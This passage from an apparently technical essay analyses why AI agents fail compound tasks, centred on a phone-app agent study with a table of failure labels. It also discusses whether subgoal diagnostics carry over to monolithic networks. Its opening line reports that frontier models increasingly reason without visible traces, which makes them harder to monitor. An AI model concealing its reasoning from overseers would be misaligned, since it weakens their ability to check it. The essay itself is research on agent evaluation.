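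The subtasks a model writes down may also become a less complete record of its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Subgoals imposed from outside

Even if a network has no subgoal that researchers can read or trust, an engineer can divide the task into subgoals and check which ones the agent completed. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps. Each agent is a single network that takes an instruction, a screenshot and a history, and outputs a tap or other action. The tasks come from small programs that link simpler tasks. One task asks the agent to find the alarm whose label contains "sleep" and use that label as the title of a calendar event. The program also supplies the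 correct values and a way to check the result.

He and colleagues trained a model on simple tasks only, then tested it on 253 combined tasks whose parts it could reliably complete on their own. It succeeded 71.3% of the time overall. But on 42 of the tasks, it succeeded in at most two of eight runs, with an average success rate of 9.2%.

They then trained the model further on 200 combined tasks that shared no parts with these 42. In one version, the goals within each task were independent. In the other, later goals depended on earlier ones, as in the alarm task.

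To sort the failures, they applied fixed rules to the logged screens, the actions and the final state, without using a model as a judge. Each failed run received the first label that applied:

- **Omitted subgoal:** the agent skipped a required part but went on with a later one.
- **Wrong object:** it performed an operation on something other than the target.
- **Wrong value:** it entered something other than the correct value.
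- **Early stopping:** it completed one part, or visited the page with the information it needed, and ended the run without leaving that page.
- **Failed transition:** it got that far and moved on, but never reached the page for a remaining part.

The table shows the results for 336 runs of each model. The early-stopping counts are the failures left after subtracting the other four labels.

| Result on the 42 tasks | Simple tasks only | With independent goals | With linked goals |
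|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 9.2 | 40.8 | 60.1 |
| Omitted subgoal | 60 | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong object | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong value | 38 | 33 | 20 |
| Early stopping | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Failed transition | 126 | 86 | 69 |

Practice with several goals at once was enough to prevent most omissions, but errors with objects and values fell much more when the goals were linked. Some of the improvement over 9.2% may be luck, because He and colleagues selected these tasks for their low scores, which tend to rise on a retest. That effect would not explain the 19-point difference between the two kinds of extra training.

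The labels are useful for choosing training data, but they describe behaviour and don't locate a cause inside the network. In the alarm task, the model trained on simple tasks found the right alarm, typed the event's name into the alarm's label and stopped without opening the calendar. Under the rules, this counts as a wrong object.

The log is consistent with three explanations. The network may have formed the subgoal of renaming the alarm. It may have had the right subgoal but edited whatever was on the screen, as it often did in training. Or it may have misread the instruction and confused the source with the target. In a hierarchical agent, the first would be a subgoal error, the second an execution error, and the third a misreading that both modules might share.

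The cause of a failed transition between subgoals can also be unclear. The model could publish a post when that was the whole task, but when it had to post a contact's signature, it read the signature and never reached the page for posting. He and colleagues conclude that training on simple tasks does not teach a model to carry results from one subgoal to the next. However, the second part of a combined task starts on the screen where the first part ended, and the model may never have had to start that task from there. Some of these failures may therefore be ordinary navigation errors.

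The order of the rules also affects the counts, because a run that fits two labels gets only the one whose rule comes first. According to He and colleagues, this order does not represent which error happened first or which caused the other.

More reliable labels would not solve the problem, because people and models could agree on a plausible cause that is wrong. For failures on other benchmarks, He and colleagues had a language model choose between categories such as "visual grounding failure" and "reasoning & planning failure". On 50 runs, it agreed with two human annotators 94% and 96% of the time, which shows only that the categories are clear enough to apply consistently. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. That event "records an outcome, not its cause", because the robot may have had an outdated estimate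 of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp or moved too late.

An engineer can narrow down the cause by giving the network one subgoal at a time. In the alarm task, the engineer would pause the run once the agent has found the label, then tell it to give the calendar event that title. If the agent succeeds from the same screen, it has the necessary skill, and the problem lies between the original instruction and that step. But the new instruction also supplies the label's text and leaves out the rest of the task, so success would not show whether the network had failed to choose the step, lost the text or confused the two objects.

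### Method, vocabulary and findings

Much of the diagnostic method carries over to monolithic networks. An engineer can still save states, rerun the agent from them, compare it with a reference agent and test it where two possible goals require different behaviour. The engineer can also supply oracle subgoals if the network accepts them as instructions, as *LADDER*'s worker did.

The full two-by-two experiment usually doesn't carry over to a monolithic network, because the network outputs no subgoals for an ideal worker to follow. It could work on a network like π0.5, if the subtasks that network writes pass the tests above.

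"Omitted subgoal" and "failed transition" can describe any agent's behaviour, as long as someone has specified the subgoals. "Subgoal error" implies that some part of the agent chose a subgoal, so applying it to a monolithic network assumes a division that nobody has shown to exist. It is safer to write that the agent went to the lamp when it should have opened the door. "Goal misgeneralization" and "capability misgeneralization" don't require this assumption, because Langosco and colleagues defined them for agents without modules.

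A finding about which level fails carries over to a network without modules only if the cause of the failure can also occur there. A monolithic agent that learns values in the same way as HIQL could have the same fault, so the same checks and repair are worth trying. The PushT manager's search exploited errors in its world model, which could happen in any agent that searches with a learned model, but not in a network that maps images directly to actions. When a worker fails because the subgoal code doesn't distinguish left from right, we can infer little about a network in which no such code passes between modules.
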